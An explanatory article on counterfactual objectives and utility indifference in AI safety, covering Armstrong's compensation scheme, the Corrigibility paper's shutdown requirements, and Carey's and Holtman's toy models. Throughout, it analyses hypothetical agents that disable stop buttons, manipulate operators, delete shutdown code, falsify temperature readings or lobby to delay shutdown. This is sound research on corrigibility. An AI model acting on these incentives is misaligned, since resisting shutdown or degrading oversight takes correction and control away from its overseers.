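# Side effects of counterfactual objectives: agents indifferent to the real consequences of their influence

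## What it means to score an outcome that did not happen

A counterfactual objective scores an artificial agent by the outcomes of a situation its designer specifies, which may differ from the agent's real situation. The designer might specify that nobody ever presses the agent's off switch, that the agent followed a fixed default routine, or that nobody reads its answer. AI safety researchers have worked on such objectives since 2010, mostly in theoretical papers, to remove an agent's reasons for interfering with the people who oversee it. They have also found that such an agent can neglect its real situation, for example by doing damage that its score doesn't count or by letting its off switch fall into disrepair.

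### Policies and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for every possible history of observations and actions. An objective assigns a number to each possible course of events from beginning to end. Decision theorists call this number utility, and machine-learning researchers usually call it reward.

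A policy rarely settles the outcome by itself, so one compares policies by their expected utility. Take the utility of each possible course of events, multiply it by the probability of that course under the policy, and add up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $h$ runs over complete histories and $U(h)$ is the utility of a history. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose policy maximises this sum. Trained systems approximate this idealisation at best, but we can use it to work out which behaviour an objective favours before anyone builds the system.

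### Why an ordinary maximiser resists correction

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI can still misbehave, but it must first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that, for almost any utility function, an agent obtains more utility if it keeps operating, so it has reason to prevent its own shutdown. It might disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. Suppose that a task is worth 10 units of utility if the agent finishes it and nothing if someone stops the agent, and that someone will press the stop button with probability 0.2. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 8.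 If disabling the button reduces its utility by 1 unit but guarantees that it finishes, the agent gets 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility will disable the button.

An agent can gain by influencing the people who supply its score, just as it can by influencing the button. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system can gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot that is rewarded during training for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the person does ask.

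Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception and for tampering with the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain by changing what the programmers believe, and so would have reason to search for ways to do this that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They would prefer a system that never runs that search. Rewarding the agent for shutting down is no better unless the reward is the right size. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the button from being pressed, and if it is too large, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing harm until they do.

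When the agent is scored only on what would happen if nobody pressed the button, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, because disabling it uses up the unit and gains the agent nothing. This removes the reason to tamper without the designer having to define tampering. The designer also does not need to understand what the task's utility function rewards, which is a large part of the appeal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, stress that designers could apply such methods to a reward too complex for people to follow. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) takes a different approach to the same problem and finds that a robot uncertain about what the human wants has a positive incentive to let a reasonably rational human switch it off.

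### Conditioning on an event and imposing it

"What would happen if nobody pressed the button" has at least two readings, and they can recommend different actions.

Suppose a wall switch controls a lamp. Someone who walks in and finds the lamp dark should raise their estimate that the switch is off. This is conditioning, written $P(\text{switch off} \mid \text{lamp dark})$, which discards the possibilities that conflict with the observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Someone who unscrews the bulb also ends up with a dark lamp, but learns nothing about the switch. This is an intervention, written in causal modelling as $P(\text{switch off} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{lamp dark}))$. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an intervention as setting a variable by some means other than the variables already in the model. Everitt and colleagues define it formally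 as replacing the function that normally determines a variable with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged.

People press stop buttons for reasons, so conditioning on an unpressed button selects the worlds where those reasons did not arise. An agent can exploit this by influencing when the button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent receives 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, or it can build a small arm that presses its own stop button whenever the coin lands tails. If it watches, an unpressed button gives no information about the coin, so its expected utility given no press is 5. If it builds the arm, an unpressed button implies heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and shuts itself down half the time. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised this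 kind of reasoning as "managing the news". Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

Imposing the unpressed state removes the advantage. The button then stays up whatever the arm does, the coin remains fair, and both actions score 5.

| Scoring rule | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
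|---|---|---|
| Condition on an unpressed button | 5 | 10 |
| Impose an unpressed button | 5 | 5 |

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might repair the fault in roughly this way, and left the details to later work. An odd consequence of the repair is that, in the imposed situation, the button stays up however hard people push it, so its state no longer carries any information about what they wanted.

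Strictly speaking, a counterfactual takes one more step than an intervention. Suppose someone pressed the button at noon and the night's work remained unfinished. To work out whether the agent would otherwise have finished it, one first infers from what happened that day which background conditions held (perhaps the machine was already overheating), then sets the button to "unpressed" and works forward under those same conditions. An intervention skips the first step and averages over all the background conditions that might have held. Researchers on AI objectives use "counterfactual" loosely enough to cover conditioning, intervention and the strict sense, so it is worth checking which calculation the agent performs in any given proposal.

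### Two plans and a stop button

Leaving something out of the score can cause harm even when conditioning and intervening give the same result. Suppose an agent runs a furnace. Plan A runs it hard and yields 10 units if nobody presses the stop button, but an emergency stop mid-run cracks the lining and does 100 units of damage. Plan B runs it gently and yields 9 units either way. Someone will press the button with probability 0.2, whichever plan the agent follows.

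| | Nobody presses (0.8) | Somebody presses (0.2) | Real expectation | Score for the unpressed case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −100 | −12 | 10 |
| Plan B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The real expectation of plan A is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$. An agent that maximises the last column still chooses plan A, 10 to 9, and leaves its owners 21 units worse off on average than plan B would. The size of the damage doesn't affect the choice, since replacing 100 with a million would leave the last column unchanged. Plan A is actually better only if the probability of a press is below 1 in 110, and the objective does not include that probability.

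The same comparison, 10 against 9, kept the agent from giving up yield to disable its button. Both results follow from giving no weight to the case where the button is pressed. A designer who wants the agent to leave the button alone without this other result has to change the objective, because no adjustment of the yields will, in general, produce one without the other.

The agent can correctly estimate the chance of a press at 0.2 and still pick plan A. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief, meaning that the agent acts as if an event were impossible, whatever its real estimate. They prove that an agent that treats an unriggable event as impossible behaves just like one that has correct beliefs and receives some constant reward $c$ whenever the event occurs. An event is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change its expected probability. In the furnace case,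 the agent with the constant reward values plan A at $8 + 0.2c$ and plan B at $7.2 + 0.2c$, so plan A is worth 0.8 more for every value of $c$. Better forecasting would not change the agent's choice, because the forecast of a press multiplies $c$, which is the same for both plans.

### Incentive and influence

An agent influences a thing if its actions change it. The agent has an incentive to influence the thing if changing it would raise the agent's score. Counterfactual objectives change the agent's incentives but can leave its influence as large as before.

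Suppose plan A also fills the hall with smoke, so that more people become alarmed and the probability of a press rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The plan's real expectation drops to −45, but its score stays at 10. The agent causes more presses even though it gains nothing from them. Influence that makes presses less likely is more worrying. If the agent can save a little effort by switching off the display that reports the furnace's temperature, fewer people will notice trouble and fewer will press. Though the agent only meant to save effort, the people in the hall are as badly informed as if it had meant to stop them from pressing.

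Everitt and colleagues define an incentive to control a variable so that it excludes side effects, even when every optimal policy changes the variable in the same way. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) say that a policy produced by their method may still systematically affect the part of the world the method is meant to protect. They conclude that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the protected thing is stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure on the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that a person's political opinions might be stable in this way, but say that stability is hard to prove.

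An agent with no incentive to influence something is also different from one that tries to keep it constant. A recommender tasked with keeping its users' opinions fixed would have an incentive to intervene when those opinions began to shift on their own.

### Three ways to fail

The failures that researchers have found in these designs fall under three heads, and a single design can suffer from all of them.

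Ignored harm is damage that the agent really does in circumstances its objective leaves out. Plan A is an example.

A bad bet is a trade that the agent accepts because its objective weights outcomes differently from their real probabilities. The furnace agent would accept a wager that gains 0.01 units if nobody presses and loses 1,000 if somebody does, although the wager loses about 200 units on average. Including the pressed case in the score again fixes this only if the weights are right. If the two cases have equal weight, the agent would also accept a wager that gains 3 units on a press and loses 1 otherwise. It counts this wager as an average gain of 1 unit, but at the real odds the wager loses 0.2 units on average. The term "bad bet" comes from *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety.

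Neglected oversight is failure to maintain an oversight mechanism, which is whatever lets people notice, correct or stop an agent: an off switch, the code that obeys it, or a well-informed supervisor. Suppose that testing the stop button's wiring lowers the furnace agent's score by a tenth of a unit. The agent is scored on a world where nobody presses the button, and the test achieves nothing there, so the agent skips it. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, specifies an agent that wants to preserve its switch and wants neither to prevent nor to cause the press. Scoring an imagined situation can meet the requirements about the press but leave the agent with no reason to preserve the switch. Soares and colleagues require more. By their definition, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate its programmers, tends to repair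 broken safety measures or at least report them, and keeps the means of correction working in any further systems it builds.

### Which situation to imagine

Designers have stipulated at least the following situations:

- No stop instruction arrives, and a compensatory reward makes up the agent's loss if one really does (utility indifference).
- Each possible instruction arrives by stipulation, with weights that the agent cannot change (causal indifference).
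- The agent followed a fixed default policy in place of its own (the policy counterfactual).
- Nobody reads the agent's prediction, so the prediction cannot affect what it is about.
- A sensitive part of the world, such as a user's opinions, keeps its present value or changes by a rule that the designers chose (one form of path-specific objective, which treats the agent's actions as having no effect along chosen causal paths).

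## Utility indifference and the compensated agent, 2010–2014

The oldest of these designs compensates the agent in utility whenever someone stops it, by an amount that leaves the agent nothing to gain from avoiding or causing the stop. According to the Arbital entry on utility indifference, Armstrong's 2010 report contained the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem.

The AI in that report has a reason to seize the detonator as long as an explosion would leave it worse off. To remove that reason, a designer might try to make destruction worth exactly as much to the AI as a successful defection. Armstrong points out that the designer would have to know what defection is worth to the AI, and a designer who knew that could simply set the value of defection to zero. His proposal doesn't require this knowledge, because it corrects the utility function using the function's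 own averages.

### A payment for each history

Armstrong puts a random event between the person's decision and the explosion. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he explains the idea again using a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. A random event on the wire lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers have to define only this event for the AI, which is easier than defining what it means for a person to press a button.

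Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the random event. In some of them the signal gets through (call these $E_1$), and in the others the event blocks it ($E_0$). Let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the AI's expected utility in each group. The compensated utility $v$ leaves the blocked worlds as they were and shifts the others:

$$v(\omega)=\begin{cases}u(\omega) & \text{if the event blocks the signal}\\ u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0) & \text{if the signal gets through}\end{cases}$$

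Suppose the AI expects 10 units if the signal fails, and an explosion is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3. An explosion is worth 0 on average, so the compensatory reward is 10, which raises the two values to 13 and 7. Their average equals the 10 units the AI expects if the signal fails, but the AI still prefers the better explosion.

Armstrong proves that, until the random event happens, the AI makes the same decisions however likely the signal is to get through. An AI that plans to defect would therefore most likely leave the explosives alone, because seizing them would add a step that could go wrong and would gain it nothing.

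The compensation has to be calculated separately for each history. A commenter explains why under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's LessWrong post about the idea. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of having a backup copy. Survival is worth 2 to it, destruction with a backup is also worth 2, and destruction without one is worth 0. Destruction is then worth 1 on average, so a single compensation of 1 covers the average difference. But if the AI learns that it has no backup, destruction is worth only 1 to it even with the compensation, so it has a reason to save itself. Armstrong's grouping avoids this because the existence of a backup is part of the history before the random event. The AI receives 2 if it has no backup and nothing if it has one.

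Armstrong would prefer a quantum measurement as the random event, partly because its probability stays fixed whatever the AI learns. If the AI worked out beforehand that the signal was certain to get through, it would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

Another commenter pointed out that a designer could get the same behaviour by setting the AI's initial probability for the worlds in $E_1$ to zero. Armstrong agreed about the behaviour but preferred to change the AI's values. A very capable AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and if it survived the event, it would know that something it thought impossible had happened.

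The same commenter doubted that compensation would help much in the case of the explosives. The compensation covers only that one device, so the AI keeps its ordinary reasons to interfere with all the others. The person at the detonator might also telephone the power plant or push another button that the AI didn't know about, so the AI would still want to avoid alarming them. It could appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong conceded that the example was not ideal, though he thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

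### What the compensated agent maximises

Soares and colleagues drop the random event and directly compare the case in which someone presses the shutdown button with the case in which nobody does. They also give the agent a separate shutdown utility function, which rewards it for stopping properly after the button is pressed.

The compensation for a shutdown has to change with the agent's prospects. If the compensation were fixed, an agent that started out indifferent and then won a lottery would have more to lose from a shutdown, and so a reason to prevent one.

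Let $a$ be the agent's plan, $N$ its normal utility, $S$ its shutdown utility, and $p$ the probability that someone presses the button under that plan. The agent receives $N$ if nobody presses and $S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

The first term is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed. The second is a penalty that cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. To find what a plan is worth to this agent, weight the two cases by their probabilities and substitute for $f(a)$:

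$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[U;\, a] &= (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{no press};\, a] + p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{press};\, a] + f(a)\big)\\
&= (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{no press};\, a] + p\,\mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{no press};\, a]\\
&= \mathbb{E}[N \mid \text{no press};\, a]
\end{aligned}$$

The shutdown utility cancels in the second line, and the two probabilities add up to 1 in the third. The agent therefore ranks its plans by their expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button.

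For the furnace agent, let $S$ be the real value of the outcome after a press, including the damage to the lining.

| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses, uncompensated | Compensatory reward | Somebody presses, compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |
| Plan B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Plan A now scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and plan B scores 9. The agent picks plan A because the compensatory reward fully offsets the loss from the cracked lining. The agent still has no reason to disable the button.

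Soares and colleagues prove this result for any pair of normal and shutdown utility functions, in a model where the agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. Before the observation, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of its normal utility that believes nobody will press the button. After a press, $f(a)$ is a constant that the agent can no longer affect, so it maximises its shutdown utility. An agent that acts many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

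### Betting against an event at any odds

Effective disbelief leads the furnace agent into a bad plan, but Armstrong and O'Rourke treat it as something that a designer might want. Their Theorem 13 is the equivalence between such an agent and one that receives a constant reward, and its proof is short. Let $Z$ be an unriggable event, and pay the agent a constant $c$ if $Z$ happens and its usual reward $R$ if it doesn't. The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is then

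$$c\,P(Z) + P(\text{not } Z)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R \mid \text{not } Z]$$

Because $Z$ is unriggable, $P(Z)$ is the same for every policy, and only the last factor can vary. An agent that had ruled out $Z$ would maximise that same factor.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the theorem with a coin. An agent that is certain of tails will bet against heads at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair will do the same if it receives a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't change that reward.

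The theorem doesn't apply to a press that the agent can cause or prevent, because such a press is not unriggable.

It also matters which case the designer adjusts. Armstrong notes that if the designer gave worlds where the signal fails the same value as worlds where it gets through, the AI would behave as if shutdown always worked.

### Changing the goal

The same kind of payment can carry an agent from one goal to another. Armstrong extended it to changes of utility function in 2015, and Armstrong and O'Rourke restated it for rewards. Suppose that an agent pursues reward $R$ until time $t$ and reward $R'$ afterwards. Just after the change, it receives a corrective reward

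$$C = V^{*}(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the history up to that point, and $V^{*}(R, h_{t+1})$ is the most any policy could be expected to earn under the old reward, given that history. $V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$ is what the agent expects to earn under the new reward by following its own policy $\pi_A$. By Theorem 17, the agent behaves optimally for $R$ up to the change and for $R'$ after it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a seamless transition.

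Suppose the owners of a furnace will switch it from glass to bricks at noon. If the agent running it spends the morning working only on glass, staying with glass would have been worth 10 units and bricks will earn it 4. Its corrective reward is the difference, 6, for a total of 10. If it spends part of the morning preparing brick moulds, staying with glass would have been worth 9 and bricks will earn it 7. The corrective reward is then 2, for a total of 9. The agent therefore prepares no moulds, and the owners get 4 units' worth of bricks instead of 7.

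Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it. If the agent valued the moulds before noon, it would gain or lose by changing which goal people were about to give it. He adds that the sacrifice may still be undesirable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that the arrangement is unstable, since an agent that deleted the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Before noon, the agent's expected total depends only on what it could have earned from glass, so it has no reason to protect the arrangements for the afternoon. (An indifferent agent can neglect its off switch for much the same reason.) As a repair, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward:

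$$C_{\varepsilon} = V^{*}(R, h_{t+1}) - (1-\varepsilon)\,V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the furnace agent's total is 10.04 without the moulds and 9.07 with them, so it still prepares none. It now has a small stake in the bricks, which gives it some reason to keep the corrective reward. But it also gains 0.04 units if the change goes ahead, so it is no longer exactly indifferent to the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that such an agent would "likely" still behave as the theorem describes.

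### A minus sign in front of a utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, both co-authors of *Corrigibility*, objected to the form of the payment. In the notation of the Arbital entry, the agent follows a normal utility function $U_X$ until someone presses the button and a shutdown utility function $U_Y$ after that, with an offset

$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_X \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_Y \mid a]$$

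The second term is a utility function with its sign reversed, and Yudkowsky and Fallenstein say that this alone should make a designer suspicious.

The problem arises when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose in the morning the agent can expect 10 units from normal operation and 4 from shutdown, so $\theta$ is 6. By the afternoon it has done well and can expect 12 from normal operation and still 4 from shutdown, so $\theta$ should be 8. If the agent judges the future by its morning offset, it disapproves of the offset its later self will use, and may act to prevent the change. Decision theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent.

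The designer can avoid this by building the later offsets into the utility function from the start. The agent then evaluates its plans with a utility function in which anything that makes a shutdown go worse also increases the offset by the same amount. If the furnace agent's plan does 100 units of damage in an emergency stop, the minus sign in the offset adds 100 units to the agent's compensation. The agent therefore acts as if $U_X$ were its whole utility function.

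The designer can't drop the penalty and keep the bonus, because the term that cancels the damage in the agent's score also removes its incentive to get someone to press. Without the penalty, the furnace agent would score $-100 + 10 = -90$ after a press under plan A and $9 + 9 = 18$ under plan B. At a press probability of 0.2, the expected scores would be −10 for plan A and 10.8 for plan B, so the agent would choose plan B, the gentle plan. But under that plan it would score only 9 if nobody pressed, so it would have a reason to get someone to press.

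Despite the minus sign, the agent has no incentive to make shutdowns go badly, for example by cracking the lining on purpose, because the extra compensation exactly matches the extra damage. The fault lies in how it plans before the press, when it can discard the options that would allow a safe stop. The objection does not show that the agent would disobey a press, because by then the compensation is fixed and the agent maximises its shutdown utility with whatever options it has left. Soares and colleagues regard this planning fault as the harder of the faults to repair, since the compensation is "fairly central to the balancing technique".

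### A ticket that always wins

Because Soares and colleagues condition on an unpressed button, an agent can gain by choosing when somebody presses it, as in their coin-and-arm example. The gain can be as large as the agent's best outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose a lottery ticket pays 1,000 units with probability one in a million. The agent buys it and builds a device that presses the stop button unless the ticket wins. If the button stays unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the plan's expected utility given no press is 1,000, although its real expected utility is 0.001. An agent that could get 10 units by doing its job would choose the ticket instead, and would shut itself down 999,999 times in a million. By 2014, critics had named this kind of device an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

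Soares and colleagues describe an agent that expects its operators to press its shutdown button after an event that its normal utility function rates very highly. The agent calculates expected utility on the condition that the button is not pressed, which makes the event look less likely. It therefore has a reason to change the operators so that they would not press the button after such an event.

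The same trick had come up in the discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. A commenter imagined a lottery with a 1% chance of winning 99 units and a 99% chance of losing 1. He argued that if he were indifferent to dying, he could play, arrange to die if he lost, and value the plan at 99. Armstrong replied that his compensation equates only worlds with the same history up to the random event. By the time the signal reaches that event, the ticket has already lost, whether or not the signal gets through. The commenter conceded the point.

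In the million-to-one case, Armstrong's version gives an agent with a losing ticket what it would have had if the ticket had lost and the signal had been blocked, which is nothing. The plan therefore scores 0.001, its real expected value. The lottery ticket example is thus an objection to conditioning on an unpressed button, but not to the basic idea of compensation. Armstrong's reply depends on the agent being unable to influence the random event, which is another reason to prefer a quantum measurement.

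His version still mishandles bets on the random event itself. Armstrong said in the same discussion that the agent counts a reward promised for a blocked signal whether or not the signal is blocked, and never counts a reward promised for a signal that gets through. Suppose a contract pays the agent 1 unit if its shutdown signal fails and takes 1,000 if the signal gets through. The agent counts the contract as a gain of 1 unit whenever somebody presses the button, although it will almost certainly lose the 1,000. After signing, it also has a reason to get somebody to press the button, which is the incentive the compensation was meant to remove. Soares and colleagues likewise say that Armstrong's version avoids one failure of their own proposal but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

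A better formula may not remove such bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both a weak form of indifference and a condition called "sane pure bets". This condition constrains the agent's preferences between actions that leave the probability of an event such as shutdown the same, as the furnace agent's two plans do.

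*All the indifference designs*, Armstrong's later survey of his own and related proposals, describes a further problem with the wire. His compensation gives the agent the value of a world in which people pressed the button and the signal failed, but the designers wanted the value of a world in which people chose not to press. People may behave very differently in the two. Somebody who presses a stop button and sees the furnace still running may cut the power. If the agent expects 10 units when nobody presses and 2 when a failed press leads to a power cut, every press leaves it 8 units worse off after compensation, so it has a reason to keep people from pressing or to guard the power supply. In 2015 Armstrong had called the AI "purely indifferent" to the press, but that holds only if a failed press would leave the AI with the same prospects as no press.

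## Why an indifferent agent need not keep its off switch working, 2015–2020

An agent that gains nothing by causing or preventing a press of its stop button may still let the button, or whatever obeys the button, stop working. Soares and colleagues therefore asked for more than indifference. They wanted a utility function that would:

1. give the agent an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button;
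2. give it no incentive to prevent a press;
3. give it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press;
4. give it an incentive to build subagents (other systems that it builds or sets running) and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise lead it to maximise its normal utility, which rewards its ordinary work.

The paper's own version of utility indifference meets the first requirement. It meets the second and third only in part, because the agent can still gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when there is bad news, as in the example of the coin and the arm. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would have a reason to dismantle it. The design fails the fourth requirement entirely. It meets the fifth if "maximise" means maximising normal utility as though nobody will press the button.

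### The price of keeping the shutdown code

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could program the machines to halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. But it will not do so if this reduces its normal utility at all, even by using a little computing time.

Their Theorem 6 generalizes this. Let $v_N(a)$ be the normal utility that the agent expects from plan $a$ if nobody presses the off switch, and let $v_S(a)$ be the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. If $v_N(a)$ exceeds $v_N(b)$ by $\varepsilon$ and $v_S(a)$ is lower than $v_S(b)$ by $\delta$, the agent chooses plan $a$ over plan $b$, however small $\varepsilon$ is and however large $\delta$ is.

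Suppose that the furnace agent's shutdown code takes up memory it could use to schedule production, so keeping the code lowers the value of the outcome by 0.01 units. If someone presses the off switch, the furnace stops safely when the code is present, which is worth 0, but keeps running and does 100 units of damage when the code is missing.

| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses, uncompensated | Compensatory reward | Somebody presses, compensated |
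|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the code | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Delete the code | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent deletes the code to save a hundredth of a unit. If the probability of a press is 0.2, this lowers the owners' real expected value from about 8 units to −12. The designer can't prevent this by adding a penalty to the shutdown utility, because the compensatory reward would rise by the same amount.

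The same theorem covers the information people need to decide when to press, although Soares and colleagues give no example of this. The furnace agent would switch off its temperature display to save a little effort, even if its supervisors then pressed too late to protect the lining. If it had to display something, and false readings took less effort to produce than true ones, it would display false readings.

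This behaviour follows from a literal reading of the fifth requirement. An agent that only maximises normal utility will always take the extra 0.01, whatever happens in a shutdown, so an agent that acts exactly like it must do the same. Soares and colleagues conclude that the fourth and fifth requirements are in tension, and that somebody has to decide how much effort an agent should put into keeping its ability to shut down. Putting this ability above everything else would be a poor answer, since the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

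They add that even defining a proper shutdown is hard. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has built could require parts of the agent to run for days.

### A detour around the button

A small gain can also lead an agent to avoid its button altogether, as Carey (2017) shows with a series of small decision trees in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to earn reward for a person while still learning what that person values. *The Off-Switch Game* had found that such a machine can have good reason to accept being switched off. Carey asks what happens if the machine's programmers made a mistake.

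In his trees, the agent's reward function has a sign error with probability 0.1. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 unit or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 units or −50. Only the person knows which. Because of the sign error, a faulty agent believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases this loses 50 units, which lowers the average result by 2.5 units. No run can earn more than 2 units, so the average is negative however the person plays.

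An off switch helps if the designer hard-codes the agent to obey it. The person first orders the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound agent follows the first order and earns 1 unit. A faulty agent ignores the first order, but the shutdown stops it before it does any damage. The average result is 0.9 units.

Carey then adds a route to the risky outcome that bypasses the state where the button works, and the faulty agent takes it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because the sound agent then shuts down too and nobody benefits.

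He next tries a compensation rule, which he calls "a very naive interpretation" of utility indifference. For shutting down, the agent receives whatever it would expect to earn by continuing, as calculated once it has reached the state in which the button works. The result depends on the price of the detour:

- If the detour costs the agent slightly more than the direct route, the agent goes to the button and lets the person shut it down. The average is again 0.9 units.
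- If the detour earns the agent slightly more, it avoids the button, and no orders from the person can produce a positive average.

The rule makes the agent indifferent between stopping and continuing once it reaches the button, but doesn't make it indifferent to reaching the button. Carey calls the design "brittle" because so much depends on whether the detour brings a trivial loss or a trivial gain. He thinks a gain is just as realistic, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing power. He adds that the detour could equally represent the agent removing its own means of shutting down.

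A designer could instead set the compensation to what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether. The agent would then be exactly indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. The designer could break the tie by having the agent defer to the person. But the agent would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

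Carey chose the probabilities and payoffs himself, so the trees show only that such failures are possible. He would like a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and should have "some small incentive" to keep it, even if much of its other code is wrong. In the furnace example, an incentive worth more than 0.01 units would be enough for the agent to keep the shutdown code.

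### The car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, answered with a design tested in a simulator and supported with proofs. In his toy world, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars per step. At first a petrol car is worth 2 units and an electric car 1. When people press a button to stop petrol production, the value of a petrol car drops to −2 and that of an electric car stays the same. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

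The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby people for an earlier or later press. Holtman sets how far one round of lobbying moves the press. The agent knows exactly how its world works and searches every course of action, so its behaviour reflects its incentives rather than mistakes in learning. Without compensation, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. If one round delays the press by a full step, the agent puts it off until the end of the factory's life.

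To find out how much compensation would stop this, Holtman let each round of lobbying move the press by 0.6 steps and varied the value of an electric car after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when the value was 1.5 units or less, and for an earlier one when it was 2.5 or more. It stopped lobbying at exactly 2 units, where ten electric cars after the press are worth as much as ten petrol cars before it. But a designer would have to know this figure before starting the agent, and if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about it.

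Following Armstrong, Holtman therefore has the agent calculate the compensation at the moment of the press:

$$f_c(x) = V(R_N, x) - V(R_S, x)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world at the press, $R_N$ is the reward function that applies before it, and $R_S$ is the one that applies afterwards. $V(R, x)$ is the most that an agent pursuing $R$ could expect to earn from that state onwards. After the sixth step, 19 steps remain. If we ignore the simulator's discount on later rewards, the agent would have earned 380 units from petrol cars and will earn 190 from electric cars, so the compensation is 190. The agent's total from then on is 380 whether or not the press happens.

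Both values are calculated from the real state of the world at the press, so, as in Armstrong's version, the agent can't gain by arranging a press after bad luck. With this compensation, the agent never lobbied, even when one round of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

### What the compensated factory looks after

The agent in this design also has a reason to preserve the goal it will follow after a press. Soares and colleagues modelled the utility function as something outside the world that nothing could alter, and Holtman thinks this partly explains their negative result. In his model the reward function is part of the world, and the agent judges any change to it by the current version.

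The second term of the compensation is then a fixed deduction of the 190 units that an agent with an intact goal would earn after the press. An agent with a corrupted goal that kept building petrol cars would earn −380 and still have the 190 deducted, which leaves it 570 units worse off than an agent with an intact goal. In one simulation, the agent could rewrite the value of a petrol car after the press. It was indifferent to raising this value to 0.5, which would not have changed what it built, but it refused to raise it to 1 or more.

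The agent will still give up its goal if it is offered enough in return. Holtman had a magical cat offer the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its compensation formula. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 units for any change to the reward function, it took about 5,000 cars to persuade the agent. However, a penalty that large might lead an agent to spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites, or to pay off anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

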